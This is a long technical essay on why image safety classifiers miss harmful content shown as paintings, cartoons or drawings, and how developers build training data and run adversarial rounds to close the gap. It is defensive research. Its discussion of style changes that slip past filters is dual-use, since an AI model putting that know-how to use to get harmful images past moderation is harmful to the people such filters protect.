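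More recent models rely less on texture, but they still don't match people. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that when shape and texture conflicted in an image, ordinary image encoders mostly followed texture, while encoders trained with guidance from language relied markedly more on shape. The test used modified pictures from a small version of ImageNet, so it is unclear how much of this shift would carry over to large commercial models. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that leading VLMs of the time were well below human level at recognising both shapes and textures. They did much better on the shapes of recognisable objects than on abstract shapes, whereas people were nearly perfect on both. A VLM may therefore cope with a painted knife because it has learned what knives look like, but do worse when a drawing reduces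 the harmful element to a few unfamiliar marks. Newer VLMs may have improved.

### Renditions and domain generalisation

An algorithm made the repainted images, so they don't show whether networks also fail on art made by people. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a test set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, embroideries, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet objects. The original ImageNet annotators were told to leave out paintings and drawings, so these styles were nearly unseen in training. ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary images of the 200 objects and 63.9% of the renditions.

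Ten times as much labelled training data from the same source barely reduced the error, to 62.8%. A deeper network, ResNet-152, lowered it to 58.7%, and training on images with painted styles applied lowered it to 58.5%. The best combination of artificial distortions reached 53.2%. Pretraining on about a billion Instagram images could also help, but Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that Instagram, unlike ImageNet, contains renditions.

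Researchers have also designed training algorithms for unseen styles, a problem called domain generalisation. A domain is a group of images with a common source or style, such as photographs or sketches. The model is trained on several domains and must then perform well on one that was not in its training data. Many of the algorithms train the model to use features that stay constant across the training domains, for example by making the embeddings of sketches and photographs statistically alike. Researchers hope these features will stay constant in the new domain too.

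Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight such algorithms with plain training, which minimises the average error over all the training images. They trained 45,900 networks on seven collections of images under the same conditions. On unseen domains, plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy and the best of the eight algorithms averaged 67.2%. They repeated the comparison with two other ways of choosing each algorithm's settings, and no algorithm beat plain training by more than one point on average. Earlier reports of larger gains probably owed much to weak baselines, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's plain training, with a larger network and careful tuning, outperformed the published results they compared it with.

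Their results also vary by style. On a collection with four domains, plain training reached 97.8% on photographs, 88.1% on art paintings, 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons, with the tested domain left out of training each time. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned whether a network trained on photorealistic images should be expected to classify cartoons, and said the easiest practical solution would be to collect a small labelled set of cartoons. That is good advice for a developer who knows to expect cartoons, but it is less useful to the operator of a safety filter, who does not choose which styles people upload.

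### Whether large encoders generalise or have seen the styles

CLIP did far better on renditions than networks trained on ImageNet, but its training data includes such images. The styles may therefore not have been new to it, although many researchers took its performance as a sign that it could handle unseen styles.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* by removing the renditions from the training data and retraining CLIP. They started with about 200 million image-text pairs, a version of the public LAION-400M collection without near-duplicates. They labelled 19,000 of the images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Images with fine-grained natural texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort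 the whole collection, setting the thresholds so that about 98% of the images selected for each group belonged there. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

At least 7.9% of the 200 million images were renditions at a strict threshold, and 13.9% were at the default threshold. For ImageNet, the figures were 0.4% and 1.2%. The researchers also found renditions in test sets of photographs, and vice versa, and made cleaned versions of both kinds of test set.

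They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each, varying only which images they used. The table shows the share of objects the models named correctly on the cleaned test sets.

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
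| Random sample of the full collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing the renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half and slightly raised accuracy on photographs. On most of the rendition test sets, the model trained on natural images had about 40% of the accuracy of a model trained on an equally large random sample. Adding more photographs did not make up for the missing styles, since this ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images.

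This is strong evidence, because the researchers held the architecture, the training method and the number of images fixed. The result may understate the effect, since at 98% precision about a million of the supposedly natural images could be something else. However, 17.8% is far above chance when choosing among hundreds of objects, so some of what a model learns from photographs does transfer to renditions. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. In the text, the researchers put the best ratio of renditions to photographs between 1:3 and 1:1, but a figure caption gives 1:1 to 3:1.

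The study also explains an earlier result that seemed to support real generalisation. Some of the same researchers had removed every training image that closely resembled a test image, and CLIP still did well on renditions. But at least 6.4% of the remaining training images were renditions of other things. Likewise, removing near-duplicates of test paintings from a safety classifier's training set makes the pictures new to the classifier without making their style new.

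Kempf and colleagues' experiments suggest that training on a variety of other styles can partly make up for a missing one. Their models named 19.5% of the test sketches correctly after training on photographs alone, 30.1% after training on photographs and four other styles, and 44.3% when the training data also included sketches of the tested objects. The other styles thus closed about two-fifths of the gap, leaving a 14-point loss from not having seen the style. When the unseen style was Quick, Draw!-type doodles, even the diverse mixture failed. Kempf and colleagues found that the models processed these drawings with few of the internal features they used for other styles, so what they had learned from those styles could not help.

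The choice of styles a developer adds matters as well as the number. Kempf and colleagues found that some styles considerably improved accuracy on the unseen style, while others slightly lowered it. *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?* (2020) reports that, for a fixed number of labelled images, a mixture of photographs and paintings made networks more robust than photographs alone, but very sparse line drawings could make them less robust. Paintings may help more because they keep much of a photograph's shading and detail.

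Having seen a style in pretraining isn't sufficient either. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) examined what predicted the accuracy of a CLIP model on each test image after further training for domain generalisation. Whether the pretraining data contained a similar-looking image predicted accuracy only weakly. A much stronger predictor was how close CLIP had placed the image to the text of its correct label before the further training. Accuracy could be almost zero when the two were far apart and was nearly perfect when they were close. This is partly to be expected, since an image that is hard for CLIP at the start is likely to stay hard, but it shows that the further training mostly failed to improve results on images that pretraining had handled badly.

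Captions may therefore matter for safety classifiers. If an encoder was trained on thousands of paintings of violent scenes with captions that give the artist, date and museum, it could have learned a lot about painting but little about which paintings show a killing. I know of no measurement of this for harmful content, and the effect may differ between categories.

### Encoder or safety head

A classifier built on CLIP can miss a painted stabbing for two reasons. The encoder may fail to represent the stabbing. Or the encoder may represent it well, but the safety head, trained on photographs, may not use that part of the embedding or may treat the painted style as evidence that the image is safe. The difference matters because a new head takes minutes to train, while a new encoder can take days on several GPUs, or far longer at the scale of commercial models.

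The head can detect style from the embedding. Mayilvahanan and colleagues averaged an unmodified CLIP encoder's embeddings of the labelled images in each group, then assigned every other image to the group with the nearest average. This method recognised 95% of one set of paintings as renditions and 80% of ImageNet's test images as natural, but only 62% of the renditions among web images. If style predicts the label in a head's training data, the head can easily learn to use it.

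Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that a network can learn the relevant feature and still rely on a spurious one. They trained a network on composite pictures of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was 38.4%, but the same network scored 94% on birds against plain grey. It had learned to tell the birds apart, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

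The remedy was to freeze the rest of the network and retrain the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of every combination. When the background matched the label in 95% of the original training images, retraining raised accuracy on the worst combination from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background had been a useful hint for most images. A safety classifier that stops using style may likewise lose a little accuracy on the photographs that make up most of its traffic.

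For texture, the same remedy worked less well. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and retrained its last layer on ordinary and repainted images. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 23.8% to 27.2%, close to the 27.6% from training the whole network on both sets, but far below the 74.5% reached on ordinary images. Retraining the last layer on repainted images alone raised the shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained on them from scratch. An encoder trained almost entirely on photographs evidently lacks some of the features needed for other styles.

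Even with a good encoder, retraining the classifier's last layer may not be enough. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested this method on realistic medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

These results suggest that the head is a plausible source of the problem in classifiers built on CLIP, whose encoder was probably trained on many paintings, and that the encoder is a more likely source in a network trained from scratch on a narrow set of images. But all of this evidence comes from naming objects or sorting birds, and a safety filter's miss rate can't be inferred from an ImageNet-R score. A knife is the same object in a kitchen and in a stabbing, so a safety classifier has to recognise what is happening as well as what is there.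 The object tests also count only the most probable of many labels, whereas a safety classifier compares a single score with a threshold. The importance of texture probably varies with the type of harm, too. Skin and blood have distinctive textures in photographs, while a hate symbol is defined almost entirely by its shape, so a change of style might reduce detection of nudity and gore more than detection of symbols.

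A direct test would use the matched scenes described earlier, with harmful and permitted versions in each style, and compare three classifiers. In the earlier hypothetical example, a classifier trained without oil paintings missed 31% of the harmful ones, and one trained with them missed 14%. The extra classifier keeps the encoder of the first frozen and gets a new head, trained on all the styles including oil paintings. The results might look like this:

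| Encoder | Head | Harmful oil paintings missed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without oil paintings | Trained without oil paintings | 31% |
| Same encoder, frozen | Retrained with oil paintings | 16% |
| Retrained with oil paintings | Retrained with oil paintings | 14% |

In this case the head, which had not used available information, would account for 15 of the 17 points, and the encoder for 2. If the middle figure were 29% instead, the encoder would account for most of the gap. The new head should be the same size as the old one, because a much larger head could learn to extract features that the original could never have used.

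Testers can also check, without any training, whether CLIP places a painted stabbing closer to the text "a stabbing" than to a description of a harmless scene with the same people and setting. If it does, CLIP's embedding captures the stabbing, and the safety head is the more likely cause of a miss. A VLM used as a moderator has no separate safety head, but testers can ask it to describe the painting before they ask for a verdict. If it describes a stabbing and then calls the image safe under a policy that prohibits painted stabbings, it has recognised the content and misapplied the rule. If the description omits the stabbing, the model probably didn't recognise it, although it may have recognised it and left it out.

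## Making training images with an image generator

A classifier needs labelled examples of both harmful and permitted paintings to learn to recognise painted violence, but public image-safety datasets are small and narrow. An image generator can supply pictures in almost any style. Developers still have to check what each picture actually shows and keep the classifier from learning the generator's quirks instead of recognising harmful content.

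### Labels taken from prompts

OpenAI ran into the labelling problem when it built a filter to detect "racy" images (nudity and sexual content) in the output of DALL·E 3, its 2023 image generator. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the filter had the same basic design as Schuhmann's detector, a frozen CLIP encoder with a small scoring head, and getting accurate training data was one of the main difficulties.

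At first, OpenAI labelled the images by their prompts. A text moderation model classified each prompt as safe or unsafe, and every image generated from that prompt got the same label. This costs almost nothing, but the images don't always match their prompts. Prompts flagged as unsafe sometimes produced harmless images, and OpenAI's testers found that innocuous prompts could produce racy ones.

Errors of this kind probably do more damage than random ones. Suppose many of the flagged prompts describe bedrooms, and 40% of the resulting pictures show only a person asleep. Those pictures are all labeled "unsafe", so the classifier learns to treat a bedroom as a sign of harm. The classifier that OpenAI trained on prompt labels wrongly flagged 22.3% of permitted images on its main test set.

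To correct the labels, OpenAI ran the images through a commercial Microsoft service that scores each one for raciness. OpenAI found the service's yes-or-no output unreliable for this purpose, so staff ranked the images by score, checked a sample of 1,024 by hand, and used the results to choose the score at which to relabel images across the dataset. The false positive rate, which was 16.9% after some tuning of the training settings, fell to 9.6% with the cleaned labels, while recall barely changed.

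How often prompt labels are wrong depends on the generator and the prompts. Qu and colleagues searched the Lexica gallery of generated images with keywords for unsafe content and judged only 2,216 of the 7,117 results (31%) to be unsafe. Another 40% were safe, and the rest were too unclear to label, so the keywords would have been wrong more often than right as labels. Because the search covered existing images, it doesn't directly measure how often generators ignore their prompts, and the same keywords gave a similar share of unsafe images on the web (32%). For *PromptGuard* (2025), a project to make generators safer, researchers checked the images from 789 malicious prompts by hand and discarded those that already looked safe.

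*Noisy Label Refinement with Semantically Reliable Synthetic Images* (2025) is more optimistic, treating generated images as consistent enough with their labels to be used to correct the labels of real ones. Both views can be right if how well generated images match their labels depends on the subject. A generator that reliably draws a cat may be much less reliable with content that its developer has tried to keep out of it.

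### Small regions and matched pastes

Even with cleaner labels, the DALL·E 3 filter tended to miss pictures that were harmless except for one small area. OpenAI made training examples for this case from 100,000 racy and 100,000 non-racy images. It pasted a racy image over a randomly placed region covering 20% of each non-racy image. In a second copy of the same non-racy image, it filled the same region with another non-racy image.

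The second copy is a hard negative, a permitted image that closely resembles a prohibited one. The training set needs it because a pasted rectangle has visible edges. If every image with such edges were racy, the classifier could label them all correctly from the edges alone.

The arithmetic of training shows how the pair prevents this. In a logistic classifier like the toy one above, each training step changes a feature's weight in proportion to (label − score) × feature, added up over the images. The label is 1 for a racy image and 0 for a permitted one. Let p₁ be the current score of the image with the racy paste and p₂ the score of its safe twin. The pasted edge is present in both, so its weight changes in proportion to

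(1 − p₁) + (0 − p₂) = 1 − p₁ − p₂

The racy content is present only in the first image, so its weight changes in proportion to 1 − p₁. Early in training, when the classifier can't tell the two images apart, both scores might be 0.5. The weight on the edge then doesn't change, while the weight on the racy content goes up by 0.5 (times the learning rate). Without the safe twin, both weights would go up by 0.5, and the classifier would learn the edge as readily as the content. The rest of the picture is also identical in both images, so it cancels in the same way.

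If each harmful generated painting in the training set has a permitted counterpart with the same style and setting, the classifier cannot use style to tell them apart, just as it cannot use the pasted edge. This avoids the problem in the earlier example, where a developer added only harmful paintings and the classifier learned to block anything painted.

The table shows how each change affected the filter. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. The early-trial column appears to use images from a test release of DALL·E 3. The last column shows how many of 64 hard racy images the filter caught. Many of these images have small offending regions.

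| Version of the filter | Recall, main test | False positive rate, main test | Recall, early trial | Hard images caught, of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels mostly from prompts | 88.9% | 22.3% | 73.5% | 1 |
| Training settings tuned | 87.6% | 16.9% | 83.0% | 7 |
| Labels cleaned | 87.4% | 9.6% | 89.8% | 24 |
| More cleaned data | 88.2% | 10.6% | 92.5% | 31 |
| Pasted regions added | 88.1% | 10.4% | 92.5% | 41 |
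| Three crops per image | 88.1% | 10.4% | 93.9% | 50 |

The pasted images raised recall on the hard set from 48.4% to 64.1% without increasing false positives on the main test. They did not change recall on the early-trial images, so they seem to help only with the problem they were designed for. Clean labels accounted for 24 of the 49 extra images that the final version caught, compared with 10 for the pasted images. The figure of 10 is also uncertain because the number of images is so small. If the pasted images had led the filter to catch 15 new images and lose 5 old ones, the gain would be only just distinguishable from chance.

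The last row comes from a change at inference, when the filter is in use. The filter had scored only a square from the centre of each picture, which covers half of a picture twice as wide as it is tall. OpenAI had it score three squares instead and keep the highest score. This caught nine more hard images with the improved filter, but only one more with the original. The extra squares evidently help only if the classifier can recognise the content in them. Taking the highest of three scores can only increase false positives, yet the rate on the main test is exactly the same as before. Perhaps the images in that test are square, in which case the three crops are identical and the test can't detect an increase.

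OpenAI didn't report results for a version trained without the safe pastes, so their contribution is unknown. It also chose the racy images from those that an existing classifier had scored highly. This kept the labels clean, but it favours harm that the classifier already detects. A harmful painting with a score of 0.38 would never have been chosen as a racy example, and one with a low enough score could have ended up among the non-racy ones. The pastes therefore taught the filter to find familiar content in new places and at new sizes, but there is no reason to expect that they taught it new styles.

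### Combining topics with styles

Google explicitly varied image style in the training data for ShieldGemma 2. The generation method comes from *Orchestrating Synthetic Data with Reasoning* (2025), which introduced Simula, a system for making datasets without starting from existing examples. The developers first write down the policy, its exceptions and a few examples. A language model then creates a tree of options for each way images can vary, including topic, people shown, context, region and style. A topic tree for dangerous content might start with broad subjects such as terrorism and branch into narrower ones such as weapons.

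The system took one leaf from each tree and wrote a prompt that combined them. The styles mentioned in *ShieldGemma 2* include pixel art, vintage images and Pointillism (painting with small dots of colour). Google's image generator Imagen then turned the prompts into about 10,000 images for each of three policies (sexual content, dangerous content, and violence or gore). That number can cover only a fraction of the possible combinations. The developers looked at the results and adjusted the trees and examples over several rounds.

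Detailed prompts like these probably matter more with newer generators. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a study of why modern generators are poor sources of training data, found that newer models need very detailed prompts before their images are useful for training.

Gemini 2 Flash, a VLM, labelled each image by looking at it, so an image did not get a false label when its prompt failed to produce the intended harm. Google gave Gemini the policy and a few worked examples, and had it split each decision into smaller questions. Images that failed to show the harm can be useful, because once Gemini has labelled them safe, they serve as permitted examples in much the same style and setting as the harmful ones. Such images may be common, since only 32% of the images for the violence policy in Google's test set, which was made with a similar process, were violations. But they arise by accident,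 and the method does not guarantee the same mix of harmful and permitted images in every style.

Generated images were a minority of the training data. Google added 120,000 pictures from WebLI, its collection of about 10 billion web images with captions. It ran a text classifier on the captions of a random sample and kept images whose captions were given a probability above 0.1 of violating some policy. The low cut-off let in many borderline pictures but did little to bring in art that shows harmful content, because a painting of a massacre with a museum-style caption would probably have been left out.

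For half of the training data, the model learned to answer only "Yes" or "No". For the other half, it also learned to give a short reason, which another language model had condensed from Gemini's longer reasoning. Google added the reasons to improve the model's reasoning about safety, but did not report results for a version trained without them.

### Borderline cases

Google also added images chosen to be difficult to classify. It found prompts that ShieldGemma 1, its earlier text classifier, labeled differently from a much larger Gemini-based judge, then generated images from them. Some were harmless prompts that ShieldGemma 1 had flagged, and others were harmful prompts that it had passed. Training images made or selected because a classifier is likely to misjudge them are called adversarially generated examples. In this case, ShieldGemma 1 classified only the text prompts, so its errors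 were a proxy for those of an image classifier.

To measure the effect, Google trained another version without the borderline data and compared the two on about 500 generated images per policy. Without the borderline data, F1 fell from 93.7 to 91.3 for dangerous content and from 85.0 to 82.3 for violence. It stayed at 88.6 for sexual content.

F1 doesn't show which kind of error changed, so the table converts Google's precision and recall figures into approximate numbers of images, assuming exactly 500 per policy.

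| Policy | Wrongly flagged, without → with borderline data | Missed, without → with borderline data |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 29 → 25 of 305 permitted | 17 → 20 of 195 harmful |
| Dangerous content | 27 → 14 of 165 permitted | 30 → 27 of 335 harmful |
| Violence and gore | 45 → 35 of 340 permitted | 17 → 15 of 160 harmful |

Nearly all the improvement is in false positives, which fell from about 101 to 74 across the three policies. The number of missed images barely changed, from 64 to 62. Google could have lowered the threshold to trade some of the reduction in false positives for fewer misses, so the borderline data may still be useful to an operator who mainly cares about recall. However, removing the borderline images also shrank the training set, and Google did not report a version that replaced them with the same number of ordinary images. Some of the gain may therefore come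 from having more data.

Using ShieldGemma 1 as the stand-in also limits what a classifier can learn about style from the borderline data. A prompt is difficult for ShieldGemma 1 when its wording is ambiguous. It would easily classify a plain description of a stabbing in pixel art, so the search would skip that prompt even if the image were very hard for an image classifier. To find images that are difficult because of their style, a developer has to generate them first and run an image classifier on them. If the developer used the current image classifier and repeated the search after each round of training, the method would become training against an attacker that learns.

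### Testing on images from the same pipeline

Google's internal test images came from a pipeline similar to the one that made the training images. High scores therefore show that the model learned the kinds of pictures this pipeline produces, and part of what it learned could be specific to Imagen. Google did not hold out any style or report results by style. A model that had learned only what Imagen's pointillist violence tends to look like, and nothing that transfers to other pointillist images, could do just as well on this test.

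ShieldGemma 2 learned from Gemini's labels, so Gemini's mistakes are another concern. If those mistakes depend on style, they can recreate a shortcut that the developer has tried to remove. Suppose half the training images in each style are harmful, and the labeller misses 5% of the harmful photographs but 30% of the harmful pointillist pictures. It then labels 47.5% of the photographs and 35% of the pointillist pictures as harmful, so the odds of a "harmful" label are about 1.7 times as high for a photograph. The classifier can reduce its training error by giving pointillist pictures lower scores, even though the developer balanced the two styles. A test with labels from the same source would count the resulting misses as correct. The description of Google's test set mentions a step to validate the labels, but not whether people carried it out.

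Google also tested ShieldGemma 2 on images from UnsafeBench, which did not come from its pipeline. It kept only categories close to its own policies and relabelled the images, which left 603. On sexual content, the model had an F1 of 64.2, compared with 88.6 on the internal test. A good part of the drop probably comes from the relabelling rather than a failure to generalise. UnsafeBench counts suggestive poses as unsafe, while Google's policy prohibits only explicit sexual acts and erotic nudity, so many images changed from unsafe to safe. Having fewer harmful images lowers F1 even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. With its rates from the internal test, ShieldGemma 2 would get an F1 of 64.2 if about 8% of the images were harmful. Google did not give the actual share.

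Scores for models not trained on Google's generated data fell by similar amounts. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini went from 80.3 to 57.1, and Gemma 3, the model from which Google built ShieldGemma 2, went from 82.5 to 50.4. ShieldGemma 2 thus kept a clear lead over Gemma 3 on images from elsewhere. This is reasonable evidence that its training taught it something general about sexual content or the policy, but the training data also included 120,000 web images, so it's impossible to credit the generated ones in particular.

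For violence and dangerous content, so few harmful images were left after relabelling that Google reported false positive rates instead of F1, at 4.1% and 11.3% respectively. These rates don't measure how many harmful images the classifier missed, in any style.

### Generated images with human labels

PerspectiveVision, the classifier that Qu and colleagues built after running UnsafeBench, avoids some of these problems because people had labelled all of its training images. The developers fine-tuned LLaVA, one of the VLMs they had tested earlier, on 80% of UnsafeBench, about 8,100 images split almost evenly between web pictures from LAION-5B and generated ones from Lexica. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Users had made the generated images for their own reasons, so the styles reflect what people ask generators for rather than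 a developer's list.

For comparison, they trained two classifiers on CLIP embeddings of the same images. One had a separate small head for each of the 11 categories, and the other used learned text embeddings, like Q16. They tested all the models on the remaining 20% of UnsafeBench and on five outside datasets. The table gives F1 scores.

| Test set | PerspectiveVision | CLIP with trained heads | GPT-4V | Includes permitted images |
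|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench, remaining 20% | 0.844 | 0.859 | 0.717 | Yes |
| Photographs with moral ratings (Q16's training data) | 0.557 | 0.365 | 0.532 | Yes |
| 800 generated images (MultiHeaded's training data) | 0.675 | 0.654 | 0.577 | Yes |
| Pornography, photographed and drawn (from NudeNet's training data) | 0.986 | 0.954 | 0.991 | No |
| Self-harm | 0.948 | 0.801 | 0.924 | No |
| Violent behaviour | 0.908 | 0.740 | 0.921 | No |

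Qu and colleagues report average scores of 0.836 for PerspectiveVision and 0.830 for GPT-4V on the outside datasets. The plain averages of their published scores are 0.815 and 0.789, so PerspectiveVision's lead may be larger than they report. But most of the average comes from three datasets that contain no permitted images, so false positives are impossible on them.

The CLIP classifier with trained heads had the best score on the held-back part of UnsafeBench but the lowest average on the outside sets. Testing a classifier on a random split of the dataset it was trained on, as in Google's internal test, is evidently a poor measure of its performance on images from elsewhere.

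The 800 generated images are the most informative of the outside sets, since they include permitted pictures and GPT-4V had trouble with them. Qu and colleagues attribute PerspectiveVision's advantage to the generated images in its training data. This is plausible, but they did not train a version on web images alone, and familiarity with Stable Diffusion's output could again explain part of the advantage.

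PerspectiveVision was also much harder to fool with adversarial perturbations, although its training data contained no perturbed images. Averaged over the three optimised methods, the original LLaVA kept 65% of its correct verdicts on web images and 57% on generated ones. The fine-tuned version kept 94% on the UnsafeBench test images and 89% on the 800 generated images. Fine-tuning may have made the model more confident, which could explain the improvement. But greater confidence wouldn't necessarily help with a painting that the model already misreads, and Qu and colleagues did not run PerspectiveVision on the oil paintings from their repainting experiment.

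### Hard negatives from new questions and small edits

A developer can also make hard negatives by keeping the same image and changing the question. Qu and colleagues did a simple version of this when they showed LLaVA an unsafe image with a policy that listed only categories the image did not violate, and trained the model to answer "safe".

Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, used this approach on a much larger scale. Shieldstral is a 3-billion-parameter classifier from Mistral that answers one yes-or-no question about an image, a text or both. Its training data includes about 4.5 million samples with images. The developers considered modifying images at scale too hard, so they had a language model write around 2,000 questions covering 14 kinds of visual harm. About 30% of the questions are reversed, such as asking whether an image is free of violence. For hard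 negatives, they paired an image with a question about a closely related harm that it does not show. A vision-language model then scored every pair, and the developers removed those that looked mislabelled. They filtered the plentiful "no" pairs more strictly than the rare violations.

When the same picture appears once with a question whose answer is "yes" and once with a question whose answer is "no", nothing in the picture alone, including its style, predicts the answer. These pairs teach the classifier which harm a picture shows, but a filter for stylised images also has to learn whether a picture shows any harm. Shieldstral depends on ordinary safe images for this, many of them from object-recognition datasets. If those are mostly photographs while the harmful images include more drawings, or the reverse, style could still predict the answer.

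Calvi and colleagues did not measure what the image hard negatives contributed. For text, adding generated examples with closely related questions raised F1 from 61.1 to 84.4 on a set of fine-grained policies. Recall rose from 46% to 95%, but precision fell from 91% to 76%. The same language models had written both the training data and this validation set.

Shieldstral performs well on images overall. Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, reports an F1 of 81.8 on UnsafeBench, compared with 54.9 for ShieldGemma 2. The comparison puts ShieldGemma 2 at a disadvantage because Google fine-tuned it for three fairly narrow policies, while UnsafeBench covers 11 broad categories. The model card also lists leftover label noise as a limitation of Shieldstral, despite the filtering.

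The best counterpart to a harmful painting in a classifier's training set is the same painting with the harm removed. Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) made such pairs with an image editor in *SafetyPairs*, much as Piao and colleagues did. They started from unsafe images because an unsafe image usually has one feature that makes it unsafe, such as blood or a weapon, and removing that feature gives a more realistic result than adding harm to a safe image. A language model wrote the edit instruction and about five yes-or-no questions about what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. GPT-4o then answered the questions for each edited image, and the researchers kept only the images with every answer right.

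The pairs are difficult for current models. Eight VLMs were 0.2 to 5.0 points less accurate on them than on the dataset that supplied the unsafe images, and none exceeded 76%. The most common error was to label both images in a pair safe. The more similar CLIP's embeddings of the two images were, the more often LLaVA, which uses CLIP's encoder, got them wrong. A new scoring head might therefore not be enough for the hardest pairs, because the encoder's embeddings of the two images are nearly the same. Helbling and colleagues also report that small guard models learn more from limited data when the training set includes such pairs.

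Only about 22% of the edits made to create the pairs were kept, because the automatic check rejected 72% and the researchers rejected 23% of those that passed. At that rate, a developer who wanted 10,000 safe counterparts for harmful paintings would need to make around 46,000 edits and check about 13,000 of them by hand. Image editors have improved since 2025, which should lower these numbers, but they may do worse on paintings than on photographs.

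## Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

ShieldGemma 2's borderline training images came from a single search for errors. A developer can also repeat the search after each round of training to find new training images that the classifier still gets wrong. This is a form of adversarial training, which researchers have mostly studied as a defence against small pixel changes. The same general procedure applies to style variants, but without the mathematical guarantee that is possible for small pixel changes.

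### The min-max objective

Adversarial training looks for the classifier weights θ that achieve

min_θ E_(x, y) [ max_(x′ in N(x)) ℓ(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here x is a training image and y is its label, 1 for harmful and 0 for permitted. The allowed set N(x) contains x and all the altered versions of it that an attacker may use. The classifier, with weights θ, gives a version x′ the score f_θ(x′), and the loss ℓ measures how far that score is from the label. The inner maximum is the highest loss over all versions in N(x). E averages these highest losses over the images, and the outer minimum is taken over the weights, to make that average as small as possible.

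Training alternates between the two problems, as *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) sets out. With the weights fixed, an attack program searches for the worst version x† of each image in a small batch. The training algorithm then changes the weights to lower the loss on those versions:

θ_new = θ − λ × (average over the batch of ∇_θ ℓ(f_θ(x†), y))

The gradient ∇_θ ℓ gives the effect of each weight on the loss, and λ sets the size of the step.

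The toy classifier from earlier gave a harmful photograph a score of 0.73 and the same scene in oil paint 0.38. The usual loss for a harmful image is −ln(score), so the losses are 0.31 and 0.97. If N(x) contains only these two images, the inner step selects the painting because it has the higher loss, and the outer step changes the weights to raise its score. With the weights that ignore style, both images score 0.82, and the worst loss falls from 0.97 to 0.20.

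With a threshold of 0.5, a harmful image passes only if its loss exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. If the highest loss over N(x) is below that, no version in N(x) can pass. Researchers can sometimes prove this when N(x) contains every image that differs from x by at most ε at each pixel. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't prove it, because the search may miss the version with the highest loss, but the claim that no version can pass still has a precise meaning.

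### Replacing the pixel limit

To cover changes of style, N(x) would have to contain every image that keeps the harmful content of x. For a photograph of a stabbing, that means every painting, cartoon and engraving of it, including those in styles nobody has invented yet. No formula describes this set, so a program can't check membership by comparing pixels. A person or another model has to check whether each candidate still shows the stabbing.

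The search also gets harder. A pixel attack can move in whatever direction raises the loss and clip any pixel that goes over the limit. An attacker that changes style can only try images its generator can make, and must discard any the judge rejects. It therefore searches only part of N(x), and even with a perfect judge, the highest loss it finds may be far below the highest loss in N(x).

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) calls an adversary unforeseen if its allowed set includes the whole set used for training and more. Anyone who can use all the training styles and one other therefore qualifies. A low loss after training shows that one generator, checked by one judge, found few misses, but it does not bound the miss rate in other styles.

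### One round, step by step

A round begins with harmful scenes and a generator that depicts them in new styles. Suppose the generator makes 10,000 paintings, of which 9,000 still show the harm and 1,000 no longer do. The developer runs the current classifier on all of them and keeps the ones it labels safe. If the classifier misses 10% of the harmful paintings and correctly labels 90% of the harmless ones safe, the developer keeps 900 harmful paintings that it missed and 900 harmless ones that look like misses but were labeled correctly.

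The next step is to check that the paintings still show the harmful content. A judge who is right 95% of the time keeps 855 of the real misses and wrongly keeps 45 of the harmless paintings. The table compares this round with a later one in which the classifier misses only 1% of harmful paintings and everything else is the same.

| | Early round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful paintings the classifier passes | 900 | 90 |
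| Harmless paintings the classifier passes | 900 | 900 |
| Real misses the judge keeps | 855 | 86 |
| Harmless paintings the judge wrongly keeps | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong labels among the new "harmful" images | 5% | 34% |

The judge is equally accurate in both rounds, but real misses have become rare while the number of harmless paintings has stayed the same. A judge may therefore be reliable enough for the first round but not for the fifth.

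The developer then adds permitted images that match the harmful ones in style and setting, so that the classifier can't learn to block the style itself. It retrains the classifier on the old and new images together, then tests it on fresh ones. The tests should cover photographs, every style from earlier rounds, the style just attacked and at least one style withheld from the attacker, with harmful and permitted images in each. Only the results on the withheld style can show whether the round improved the classifier's performance on new styles.

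### Rounds with human attackers

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran four such rounds on hateful text. They started with a classifier trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 public datasets. Trained annotators wrote posts to trick it, other annotators checked the labels, and the researchers retrained the classifier on the old data and the new posts. Each round added about 10,000 entries.

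From the second round on, half the entries were contrast sets. To make one, an annotator changed a post just enough to reverse its correct label, for example by redirecting an insult from an ethnic group to the local council. Contrast sets serve the same purpose as matched permitted images.

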